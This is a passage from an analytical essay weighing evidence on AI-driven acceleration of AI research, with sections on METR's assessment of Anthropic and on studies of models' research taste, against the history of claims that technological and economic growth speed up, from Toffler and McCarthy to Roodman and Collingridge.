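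Anthropic also surveyed 130 of its research employees in March 2026. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would with no AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the estimates of employees who had thought about the question in some detail nearer to 1.5 times.

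The company's tests of research ability are more informative because they compare models on the same task. In one test, Claude must make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training is unlikely to speed up this much, but the increase within a year is still large.

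In one experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

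Claude's judgement is harder to assess. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time and the best of April 2026 won 64%. But the models won only about 20% of the time in 127 other moments, when the researcher had already made a strong choice. If all decisions were like one group or the other, researchers would have to go wrong in more than two-thirds of them for the April model's suggestions to be better more often than their own.

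### METR's assessment

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published an outside assessment on 5 November 2026, after its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They had access to unreleased models' scores, data on training and computing power, and about fifteen interviews with key employees.

Their main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also considered other evidence and thought the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

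METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but with great uncertainty. These figures suggest that Anthropic would have sped up to about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and that AI multiplied that pace by about 1.6. Employees who used the company's most capable internal model gave far higher estimates, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had given them in informal polls with little thought, and because a company doesn't speed up as much as each employee does. Employees may also have been counting jobs they wouldn't have bothered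 to do without AI.

The benchmark figure has weaknesses. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and models may have improved less at other tasks. METR also thought that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been unusually slow. If it had run a fifth below the normal pace, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. However, further automation could speed up progress more, and METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent progress in the next twelve months. It was not confident about this because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

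Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That may well be true, but the public has to take the number and range on METR's word.

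Accounts differ on who commissioned the work. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the report "commissioned by Anthropic". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that Anthropic invited METR, which takes no payment for its work but receives access to models and free use of them. McCandlish wrote that "we kicked off the process" and that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions. So Anthropic started the assessment and controlled which evidence appeared, but apparently neither paid for the conclusions nor wrote them. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to like fast progress. Still, McCandlish drew attention to METR's view that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, which is an odd point to stress if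 the aim was to impress investors.

### Can models choose good experiments?

If people stopped taking part in the research, models would have to take over judging which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, a skill researchers call "taste". Two studies from the second half of 2026 measured parts of this skill and got very different results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments for a given problem. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The tested model only describes experiments and reads the results. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes and runs the code, so that programming skill isn't mistaken for research skill. Each attempt has 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited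 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared every model with the best human attempt.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the experts. Roughly speaking, it got as far in 17 hours as the best expert did in 40. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because the results vary so much from task to task. Efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for one by an expert.

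This is strong evidence that models can now do a central part of AI research at least as well as specialists. The newest models reach the experts' results much sooner, but the quality of their final results has not accelerated in the same way. Measured by final score, regardless of computing time, models have improved at a steady rate since 2023, doubling every 14.6 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the submitted solutions against the literature. Most either followed a known recipe or combined known parts, some changed a part, and none contained a new one. About 1,600 more experiments from the best runs contained none either. The human experts also invented nothing in their 40 hours, so this result counts less against the models. The experts changed an existing part in 8% of their solutions and combined known parts in 72%. But the test therefore can't show whether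 models can have the rarer kind of idea that opens up a new line of work.

All eight tasks also provide a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54. With only four tasks, this drop is not statistically significant, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see the score. But a drop is what one would expect if models depend on someone else to define success. The best experts first measured how much the score varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while the model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

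In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied judgement where no such score exists. They asked ten AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, then tested whether models could tell which of two proposals a researcher had preferred. On the final set of 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time. Other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time.

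The model's 60% may be even weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Tossing a coin for each of the 92 pairs would give 50% on average, but the result would often be five points higher or lower. The study tested nineteen models, and the best of nineteen coin-tossers would typically score close to 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, but that implies it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same question, far worse than chance. Baig and colleagues found that on such pairs models put too much weight on how well a proposal answers the question, although they were instructed not to.

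Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. The human figure of 77% comes from cases in which a researcher strongly preferred one proposal after discussion, rating it at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. The other researchers had also discussed the proposals, while the models judged alone. So experts in this field form their taste partly through discussion, and a model with a low score disagrees with them but is not necessarily wrong.

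Being good at other tasks doesn't seem to give a model this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, yet Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance. This may be because models can practise on tasks with a score as often as anyone likes, while each judgement about a proposal takes a scarce expert's time.

### What is the "self"?

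Eryk Salvaggio, writing in *Tech Policy Press*, asked what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, it is the program around a language model, while the model itself stays the same. At Anthropic, it is a whole company, including its researchers, its computers and several generations of Claude. Companies have long used their own products to make better ones. Makers of machine tools, for example, used their lathes to build better lathes, and no explosion followed, because people still had to design them.

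Salvaggio doubts that people can simply drop out of the loop. Recent progress has come largely from training models on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, which does not show that models are getting better at the other work the loop requires. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares a closed loop to a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker. As evidence he cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on research questions from papers not yet published, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but were bad at noticing when an approach had failed and they should start again.

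The comparison with a microphone goes too far, at least for problems with a reliable score. The agents in Anthropic's safety experiment also shared their training, and they far outdid two researchers. They could use an outside score to find out which of their ideas were wrong, while feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker includes no such check. But somebody has to provide the score. Eurisko had its worth ratings, AlphaEvolve has its automatic tests, and people wrote the scoring rules in the safety experiment. A loop without people would need models that can judge what is better when no test exists, and TASTE measures something close to that ability.

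The companies do not claim that AI can yet improve itself without human researchers. "We are not there yet", Anthropic wrote in June 2026, and in November METR's interviewees still described AI mainly as an assistant. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released to the public at that level. In OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, "High" means that the model helps about as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The framework has a separate level, "Critical", for models that could take over the research.

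## Was technological change really speeding up?

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, disagreed with Toffler in a short essay, also titled *Future Shock*, that he filed on his Stanford laboratory's computer in July 1971. He argued that technology had changed daily life drastically between about 1890 and 1920, but much more slowly in the thirty years before he wrote. He agreed that people were under stress, but attributed part of it to rapid social, political and ideological change over the previous five years or so. He thought people who blamed technology for that stress would try to slow technology down, when they needed to adapt to the social changes.

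McCarthy pointed to the period between 1890 and 1930, when great numbers of people got electric light, central heating, telephones, cars, films and radio. Middle-class families became able to manage without servants and move to the suburbs, and the car changed how young people courted. He saw nothing comparable after that. In his view, mass air travel in the 1950s had much less social effect than mass rail travel almost a century earlier, and television only strengthened what radio had begun.

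The essay depends on distinguishing the pace of invention from the pace of change in how people live. A nuclear power station is an important invention, but it makes no difference to somebody pressing a light switch. The argument about self-improving machines ends with the claim that people cannot keep up, which is mainly a claim about how people live.

Most of Toffler's indicators are about invention. The number of scientific journals can double without changing anyone's daily life, and only a handful of astronauts travelled at record speed while most people drove to work. His figures for household appliances come closest to daily life, and they tend to support McCarthy. The older group of appliances, which spread more slowly, included the refrigerator, which changed how families shopped and ate. The newer group included the electric frying pan, so products may have been spreading faster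 while each one mattered less.

McCarthy had no measure of his own, though. His list describes what a comfortable American family could own by 1930, and he allowed for "some delay" before the working class felt the effects. A family that got its first car, telephone and refrigerator in 1950 experienced the great change in the middle of his slow period.

He expected rapid change in living patterns to return in "another five to ten years", or between 1976 and 1981 if counted from 1971. McCarthy's copy of June 1974 gives the same interval, so the forecast either still meant 1976 to 1981 or had moved three years later. Home computers did go on sale in that period, but most American households had none until about 2000, so he was right that another wave would come but expected it about two decades too early.

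### Price's ceiling

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price measured the growth of science and concluded that it had to level off. By his count, the literature and manpower of science had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time. Price (1965) gave a reason for this regularity in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*. The average paper is cited once a year, and a new paper cites about twelve earlier ones, so each year adds one new paper for every twelve that exist, a growth rate of about 8%.

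The explanation is circular, because the citation rate follows from the growth rate. If scientists cite twelve papers in each new one, and the literature grows by 8% a year, the average paper must receive about one citation a year. The growth was also exponential, so even at its most vigorous, science was not accelerating in the sense that a runaway requires.

The exponential growth of science also could not continue indefinitely. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), as quoted by Today in Science History, Price pointed out that another hundredfold increase in the number of scientists would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". That increase would take a century if the number doubled every 15 years, or 66 years if it doubled every 10. He expected science to follow an S-shaped curve instead, growing exponentially at first and then flattening as it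 ran short of people and money. The transition between these phases lasts about three doubling times. Price thought it had begun around 1950 in the United States, the Soviet Union and parts of Europe, which put the "virtual breakdown" of the old pattern between 1980 and 1995. Poorer countries might keep the world total doubling for longer.

Whether he was right depends on what one counts. In *The Big Crunch*, the physicist David Goodstein (1994) extended Price's line for scientific journals, which reached a million by 2000, while the real number was about 40,000. But Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, in a study excerpted by Digital Scholarship, found that scientific publications were still growing exponentially. Both findings can be true because each journal can print more papers.

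Price also doubted that a count of papers measures progress. He wrote that about half of all papers come from roughly the square root of the number of authors, so in a country with a million publishing scientists, a thousand write half the papers. If the number of authors doubles every 15 years, this productive core doubles only every 30. He conjectured that the real stature of a field rises with the logarithm of its size. If so, exponential growth in papers amounts to progress at a steady pace, and Toffler's curve for scientific journals is consistent with no acceleration in discovery.

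### After 1973

Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a rough measure of how much technology contributes to the economy. In American business it grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 until 1973, three years after *Future Shock* came out, and then only about half as fast over the next two decades.

The economist Robert Gordon's history *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) explains the slowdown much as McCarthy might have. In the century after 1870, electricity, running water, the car and the telephone transformed homes and workplaces, and a country can make that change only once. Productivity growth recovered between 1996 and 2004. Gordon considered this a temporary blip and expected growth to return, at best, to its rate of 1973 to 1996, as Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) note in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

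In their own study, they asked how much research it takes to keep technology growing at a given rate. They treated a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by "research productivity". This is the same as Solomonoff's progress equation, with research productivity as the constant A, so they were testing his assumption, made without evidence, that research productivity is constant. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the average pay of men with a college degree, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired.

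Computer chips are Bloom and colleagues' clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, a steady growth rate of 35% a year, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Hall's partial count of American chip companies had suggested that doublings might not be getting harder. Bloom and colleagues included 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world, and found a large decline under every definition they used, including an eightfold fall under the most cautious one.

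| What they measured | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 6.8% a year |
| Crop yields | About 5% a year |
| Survival from cancer and heart disease | Similar to crop yields |
| Individual firms, on average | About 10% a year |
| The whole American economy since the 1930s | More than 5% a year, or 41-fold |

The study's title is a little misleading, as Bloom and colleagues admit. They define an idea as something that raises output by a fixed percentage, so a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" By their definition, an engineer who doubles a chip's transistors from one million to two million is far more productive than one who adds a million to a chip with a billion, an increase of only 0.1 percent. Some of the extra researchers may also have duplicated one another's work. Bloom and colleagues reply that research productivity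 still falls even if they halve the growth rate of research effort to allow for this.

These figures can be used to estimate b, the exponent in the modified version of Solomonoff's equations that describes how fast each doubling gets harder. In 43 years chip density doubled about 21.5 times while research productivity fell 18-fold. That makes b about 0.19, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before. The runaway disappears only when b reaches 1. With R = 0.1, a b of 0.19 delays infinity from 11 years to under 15. So the best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find weakens Solomonoff's model surprisingly little, provided that machines can do the research.

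Improving the economy as a whole seems to be much harder than fitting more transistors onto a chip, perhaps because so much of an economy consists of things like haircuts, housing and hospital care. If American productivity, after allowing for extra labour and capital, grew by an average of 1.5% a year from the 1930s to the 2000s, it roughly tripled. Research productivity fell 41-fold over the same period, which makes b about 3.4, so each doubling of the economy's productivity would take about ten times as much research as the last.

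The newest figures show that American productivity growth has partly recovered. Output per hour in American business rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. That is faster than Gordon expected, but still slower than before 1973.

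There is little sign of acceleration within those years. Productivity grew by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). It grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That last figure may rise slightly, because the Commerce Department later raised its estimate of economic growth in the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026). If hours worked stay the same, the revision would add about a quarter of a point.

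### Ten thousand years of growth

A century is a short time, and the best case for acceleration comes from much longer series. The 1960 population model with its infinity in 2026 was the work of Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois. They reasoned that animals compete as they become more numerous, while people can talk to one another and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster. They fitted 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ with the formula

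N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. Since the exponent is almost 1, the population doubles each time the remaining years halve. Von Foerster did not really believe in the infinity, as TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported at the time, and he set it on a Friday the 13th.

The formula was fairly accurate for a generation. It gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were already about 4 billion. In 1987 *Science* printed a follow-up called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, which Umpleby lists on his website. Population fell below the formula's predictions only around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The formula gives about 200 billion people for the start of 2026, when there were just over 8 billion.

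Yet the growth rate had peaked long before 1993. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) dates the peak to 1968, at 2.1% a year, and *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) dates the start of the slowdown to about 1963. Whatever had been driving the acceleration stopped within a few years of the formula's publication, but anyone who checked only the total would have found the forecast on track for another quarter of a century.

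The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). One person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so more people means more ideas for everybody. For most of history, better technology then fed more people instead of making them richer. Kremer therefore predicted that a population's growth rate would be proportional to its size. In the figures he used, which Equitable Growth lists, the average population doubling time falls from about 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to about 330 years between 1500 and 1750, and 94 years between 1850 and 1950.

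Kremer also used a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World. Thousands of years later, the regions that had started with more people had more advanced technology. This is decent evidence that population size affects technological progress, although the regions also differed in their crops, animals and climate.

The economist Robin Hanson interpreted the record differently in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He described a few long periods of roughly exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, each about a hundred times faster than the one before. On this view growth accelerated in jumps and was fairly steady in between. Hanson tentatively suggested that another jump might come within the century and bring doubling times measured in days. Three periods give only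 two jumps, which is little evidence for predicting another. But steady growth since 1973 is consistent with his model, because the model implies steady growth between jumps.

David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, fitted the longest economic series with the most care. His data run from 10,000 BC to 2019, and his model lets growth speed up as the economy gets larger, while random shocks such as plagues and wars disrupt it. One simulated history takes off by 3000 BC, while others still have not by AD 5000. Starting from the real economy of 2019, the projected economy becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years.

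Roodman gives a simple example of how such an economy speeds up. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Suppose people reinvest enough to double all four in a generation. Twice the labour, capital and skills would double output even with the old technology, and the better technology doubles it again, to 4. The same rate of saving now adds four units to each input instead of one, so each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology stayed fixed, or improved only at a set rate, growth would not run away.

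Roodman also tested his model by repeatedly fitting it to the data up to a given date and comparing its predictions with what came next. Growth was surprisingly fast in the data for 1820, 1870 and 1913, all above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, and surprisingly slow at all four points since 1990. If the model were right, high and low surprises would come in no particular order. Three high surprises in a row look more like a jump at the Industrial Revolution than a smooth curve. On the smooth curve, which reaches infinity in 2047, the world economy would now be growing by about 8% a year, more than twice the actual rate.

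### How good are the early numbers?

The early data are much weaker than the graphs suggest. Kremer took his oldest population figures from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey, and the economist Brad De Long used them too. Hanson, who replaced them, pointed out that Deevey cited no sources and that his estimates had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Experts disagree even about the population in AD 1. Kremer's series has 170 million people, while *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) gives Angus Maddison's estimate of 231 million, over a third higher.

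Estimates of ancient output are mostly based on population estimates. Roodman's starting value of $1.6 billion is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, a standard figure for bare subsistence. De Long filled a gap in his output series by calculating income per person from the rate of population growth, using a relationship observed between about 1850 and 1950. A long output record that matches the population record is therefore not a separate piece of evidence.

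Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, pressed this objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that the figures for the distant past are too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or stayed slow for a long time until one great change, the Industrial Revolution. The difference matters for forecasting because a smooth curve would suggest that growth tends to speed itself up and might do so again, while a single jump suggests only that something unusual happened once. Garfinkel's criticism seems right, since without the ancient figures the well-measured acceleration lasts only about three centuries.

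### A loop that needed people

The series disagree partly because they cover different periods.

| Series | When did doubling times shrink? | More recently |
|---|---|---|
| World population | Until the 1960s, though the early figures are poor | The growth rate has halved |
| World output | Until about 1973, most reliably from the 18th century | Roughly exponential |
| Output per person in the leading economies | Not in the past 150 years | Steady or slower |
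| Scientific papers | Not in the past 300 years | Still exponential worldwide |
| Transistors on a chip | Not between 1971 and 2014 | Steady, with ever more researchers |

The growth rate of world output depends on how one compares prices between countries. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) finds growth settling at about 2.5% a year, while Roodman's figures, which give more weight to countries such as China, imply about 3.7% between 2000 and 2019.

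So Toffler was wrong if he meant that technology in general was speeding up in 1970, at least in rich countries. The longer-run acceleration was probably real, and population helps to explain why it stopped. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) points out that families came to have fewer children as they grew richer. More output then mostly raised incomes, whereas before it had led to more people and therefore more people with ideas.

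The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019) concluded in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* that the loop could start again if artificial intelligence can turn money into researchers, as in Solomonoff's spending equation. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* similarly argues that when ideas get harder to find, a steadily growing population produces steady growth, while a population that grows with output can produce runaway growth.

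Rich countries kept growing after the loop broke because they moved a larger share of their people and money into research. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the country's population has less than tripled. This cannot continue indefinitely because, as Price pointed out, scientists would eventually outnumber people. Without machine researchers, a further slowdown seems likely.

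The decades after 1973 therefore count against Toffler and Ellul, whose accounts of acceleration did not depend on intelligent machines. They count for much less against Good or Solomonoff, because no machine was doing research on its own in those years, but they do cast doubt on how easily gains in one field spread to others. Between 1973 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip grew more than a millionfold, yet for most of that time American productivity grew more slowly than it had in the era of room-sized computers. Gains from machines that can do research might spread more widely than gains from machines that could only calculate, but the improvement over the computer's first forty years on the market would have to be large.

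## Is there a limit to how fast people and institutions can adjust?

William Ogburn developed the idea of cultural lag from cases in which people adjusted, but decades late. His book *Social Change* (1922) distinguished material culture, such as tools and factories, from the laws and customs that people use to live with it. One of his main examples was factory accidents. By about 1870 machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers, but to get compensation they had to prove in court that their employer was at fault. States began to drop that requirement only around 1910, so for about forty years injured workers and their families bore the cost of an outdated law.

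Legislators could have ended this lag by acting sooner, but not the one that Toffler added, between the pace of change and the limited pace of human response. He used the term "adaptive range" for the amount of stimulation a person can handle. Below this range people become dull, as studies of men at isolated Antarctic outposts had found. Above it their ability to cope "simply falls apart", and the result is future shock. Toffler thought researchers could find the upper limit.

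### Life changes on three cruisers

Toffler's best evidence came from a scale that Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe of the University of Washington published in 1967. It lists 43 events that require people to readjust, from the death of a spouse to Christmas. According to *The social readjustment rating scale* (Wallace, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), Holmes and Rahe asked 394 people how much readjustment each event takes, whether or not it is welcome, compared with marriage, which had a fixed score of 500. They averaged the answers and divided by ten, so marriage counts for 50 points. The death of a spouse counts for 100, moving house for 20 and a holiday for 13.

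A researcher scores a person's year by adding up the points for each event in it. Rahe later found that people with about 150 points tended to stay healthy over the following year, while those who fell ill typically had more than 300.

In August 1967 Rahe and Ransom Arthur, who headed a navy psychiatric research unit, tried to predict illness among about 3,000 men on three cruisers in San Diego harbour. Before the ships left for six months at sea, the men reported what had changed in their lives over the past year, including debts, promotions, deaths and trouble with in-laws. Near the end of the voyage, research teams joined the ships and checked the medical records. The 10% of men who reported the most change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10% who reported the least.

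This was a good design for its time. The men answered before they fell ill, so they couldn't search their memories for something to blame, and men on the same ship shared food, doctors and weather.

Toffler offered a biological explanation. Anything new sets off a brief alarm reaction in the body, and he argued that too many of these wear the body down. Pleasant excitement has a similar effect. When the Swedish researcher Lennart Levi showed films to office workers, their output of adrenaline and related hormones rose during the comedy *Charley's Aunt* as well as during a thriller. But a rise in hormones during a film is not an illness, and people have always experienced this kind of excitement.

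### A rising risk is not a limit

Rahe and Arthur themselves became more cautious. In *Life Change and Illness Studies* (1976), they wrote that the early research, which had looked back from illnesses to earlier events, had led to simplistic explanations. In the first Seattle studies, about 30% of the people with very high scores did not fall ill in the following year. Whether people fell ill seemed to depend largely on how they saw an event, how they coped and whether they had friends or family to turn to. The illnesses predicted in the navy studies were also mainly minor.

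Results conflict on whether stressful life events are linked to serious disease. *Chronic psychosocial stress*, a review of research on breast cancer, lists one pooled analysis of eight studies that found no significant link and another of seven studies that found about 50% higher odds of the disease.

The link between life events and illness in general is real but weak. A review that Wallace and colleagues cite found that life events probably explain no more than 9% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3. The navy result looks stronger partly because it compares men at the two extremes and leaves out the 80% in between.

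Some items on the scale, such as a change in sleeping habits, may also be early symptoms of illness. *Web-Based Measure of Life Events Using Computerized Life Events and Assessment Record* adds that such checklists don't record when an event happened, how severe it was or what else was going on.

The scale also has defenders. In a study described by Wallace and colleagues, Scully and colleagues found that it did predict symptoms of stress, and that the full list predicted them better than the unwelcome events alone. This supports Toffler's view that change itself is tiring, although the full list may also predict better because it covers more events. Most later researchers have concentrated on bad events, according to *Acceleration of Anxiety, Depression, and Suicide*.

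Even a strong link would be little evidence about the effects of technology. None of the 43 events is the arrival of a new machine. Technology does cause some of them, for instance when automation eliminates somebody's job, but others, such as Christmas, happen however fast technology changes. Technology also postpones some of the events with the highest scores. Medicine has made it much rarer to lose a husband or wife young, so a family in 1870 may well have had more points than a family in 1970. The scale fits Toffler's view no better than it fits McCarthy's view that the stress of his time was largely social.

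Even if change harms people, that does not mean there is a limit to how much of it they can handle. The cruiser study found that more change was associated with more illness, but it did not find a point at which men stopped coping. People also willingly accept some extra risk when they marry or change jobs.

Toffler's examples of actual breakdowns came from war and disaster. A British soldier behind Japanese lines in Burma fell asleep under machine-gun fire. During a tornado in Waco, Texas, a girl climbed through the broken window of a music shop, calmly bought a record and left. Toffler attributed such behaviour to too much novelty, but these people were also in mortal danger, which is harder to ignore than most new products.

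Toffler admitted that researchers had less direct data on too much stimulation than on too little. Nothing he cited measures the most stimulation people can adapt to. His evidence supports a link between personal upheavals and mostly minor illness, but it includes no figure for how fast technology can safely change.

### Too early to know, too late to change

Institutions face a separate difficulty, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change or stop it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, factories and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol fits this pattern. Oil companies began selling it in the 1920s. By the time governments started to act on the health risks in the 1970s, engineers had designed refineries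 and car engines around it. The United States didn't completely end its use in ordinary cars until 1996.

Suppose that the harm from a product becomes clear after ten years, and that the product is too entrenched to change after fifteen. Governments then have five years to act while change is still easy. If people adopt the product twice as fast, it becomes entrenched after seven and a half years, before anyone knows about the harm. Fast adoption can reveal some problems sooner, because a rare side effect shows up more quickly among a million users than among a thousand. But it doesn't shorten the wait for a disease that takes twenty years to develop. So there can be a pace at which institutions fail even if every individual in them is coping well. In this example it is the pace of adoption that matters, because inventions that nobody used would do no harm, however quickly they appeared.

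Toffler's remedies, published ten years earlier, depended on predicting a technology's effects. He wanted public and private bodies to review major inventions before release, asking what each might do to the environment, social life and people's values, and whether it would speed up other changes. He presented the decision as simple, writing that society should block any technology likely to do serious damage.

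Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is still easy to change, and by the time they are clear, it is hard to change. Trying out inventions in volunteer communities, as Toffler suggested, would reveal some effects early, but others appear only when nearly everyone has the product. A single village with cars, for example, would not produce traffic jams or suburbs. Collingridge put less faith in forecasts and preferred decisions that people could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong.

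Toffler also proposed a technology ombudsman, a public agency that would investigate and publicize complaints about irresponsible uses of technology and sue for damages where necessary. He gave the example of detergents, which private companies decided to sell and taxpayers then paid to clean out of the water. An ombudsman would mostly act after the damage, when change is already expensive, though the threat of a lawsuit might make companies more careful beforehand.

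Toffler's most ambitious idea was "anticipatory democracy". Ordinary citizens would serve for a few days or weeks in "social future assemblies", much as they serve on juries, and help set long-term goals. He imagined each technologically advanced country spending five years deciding what it wanted from the rest of the century.

Organizers in Hawaii tried something like this. *From future shock to social foresight*, by the futures researcher Slaughter, recounts how they asked citizens which futures they expected and wanted, turned the answers into scenarios, and had these acted out on television before a televised vote. Slaughter credits *Future Shock* with inspiring such experiments, but was struck by the contrast between "the power of the vision and the poverty of means". Most of the proposals needed much more work before anyone could use them.

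He also objected that Toffler treated change as a force from outside society and blamed "technology" for it, when particular companies and agencies choose what to develop and sell. In his reading, the book then leaves shocked individuals to adapt. This criticism is a little unfair, since Toffler wanted to let a public agency sue companies, but it identifies a real weakness. If change comes from decisions, the people who make them can slow down, and others don't have to become more adaptable.

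Readers have largely forgotten the remedies proposed in *Future Shock*. In *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (Resilience, 2020), the futurist Andrew Curry writes that the book has left behind "only the name" and a general feeling that everything is speeding up.

### A century in ten years

In the current dispute about artificial intelligence, both sides assume that people and institutions change slowly. They disagree about whether this will slow technological change.

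In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do research could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people can't leave all the resulting decisions to later, more capable machines. To illustrate this pace, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. The Manhattan Project would then begin three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, believed that the government would have taken a different and much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

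Accelerating progress would change more than the dates of events, because not everything would speed up equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people would still think, learn and talk at their usual speed, and that many institutions keep fixed schedules. During the pandemic, for example, American regulators had to give at least 15 days' notice of a meeting on a new vaccine. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also imagine a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, fifty years' worth of progress would happen during the five years of national reflection that Toffler wanted.

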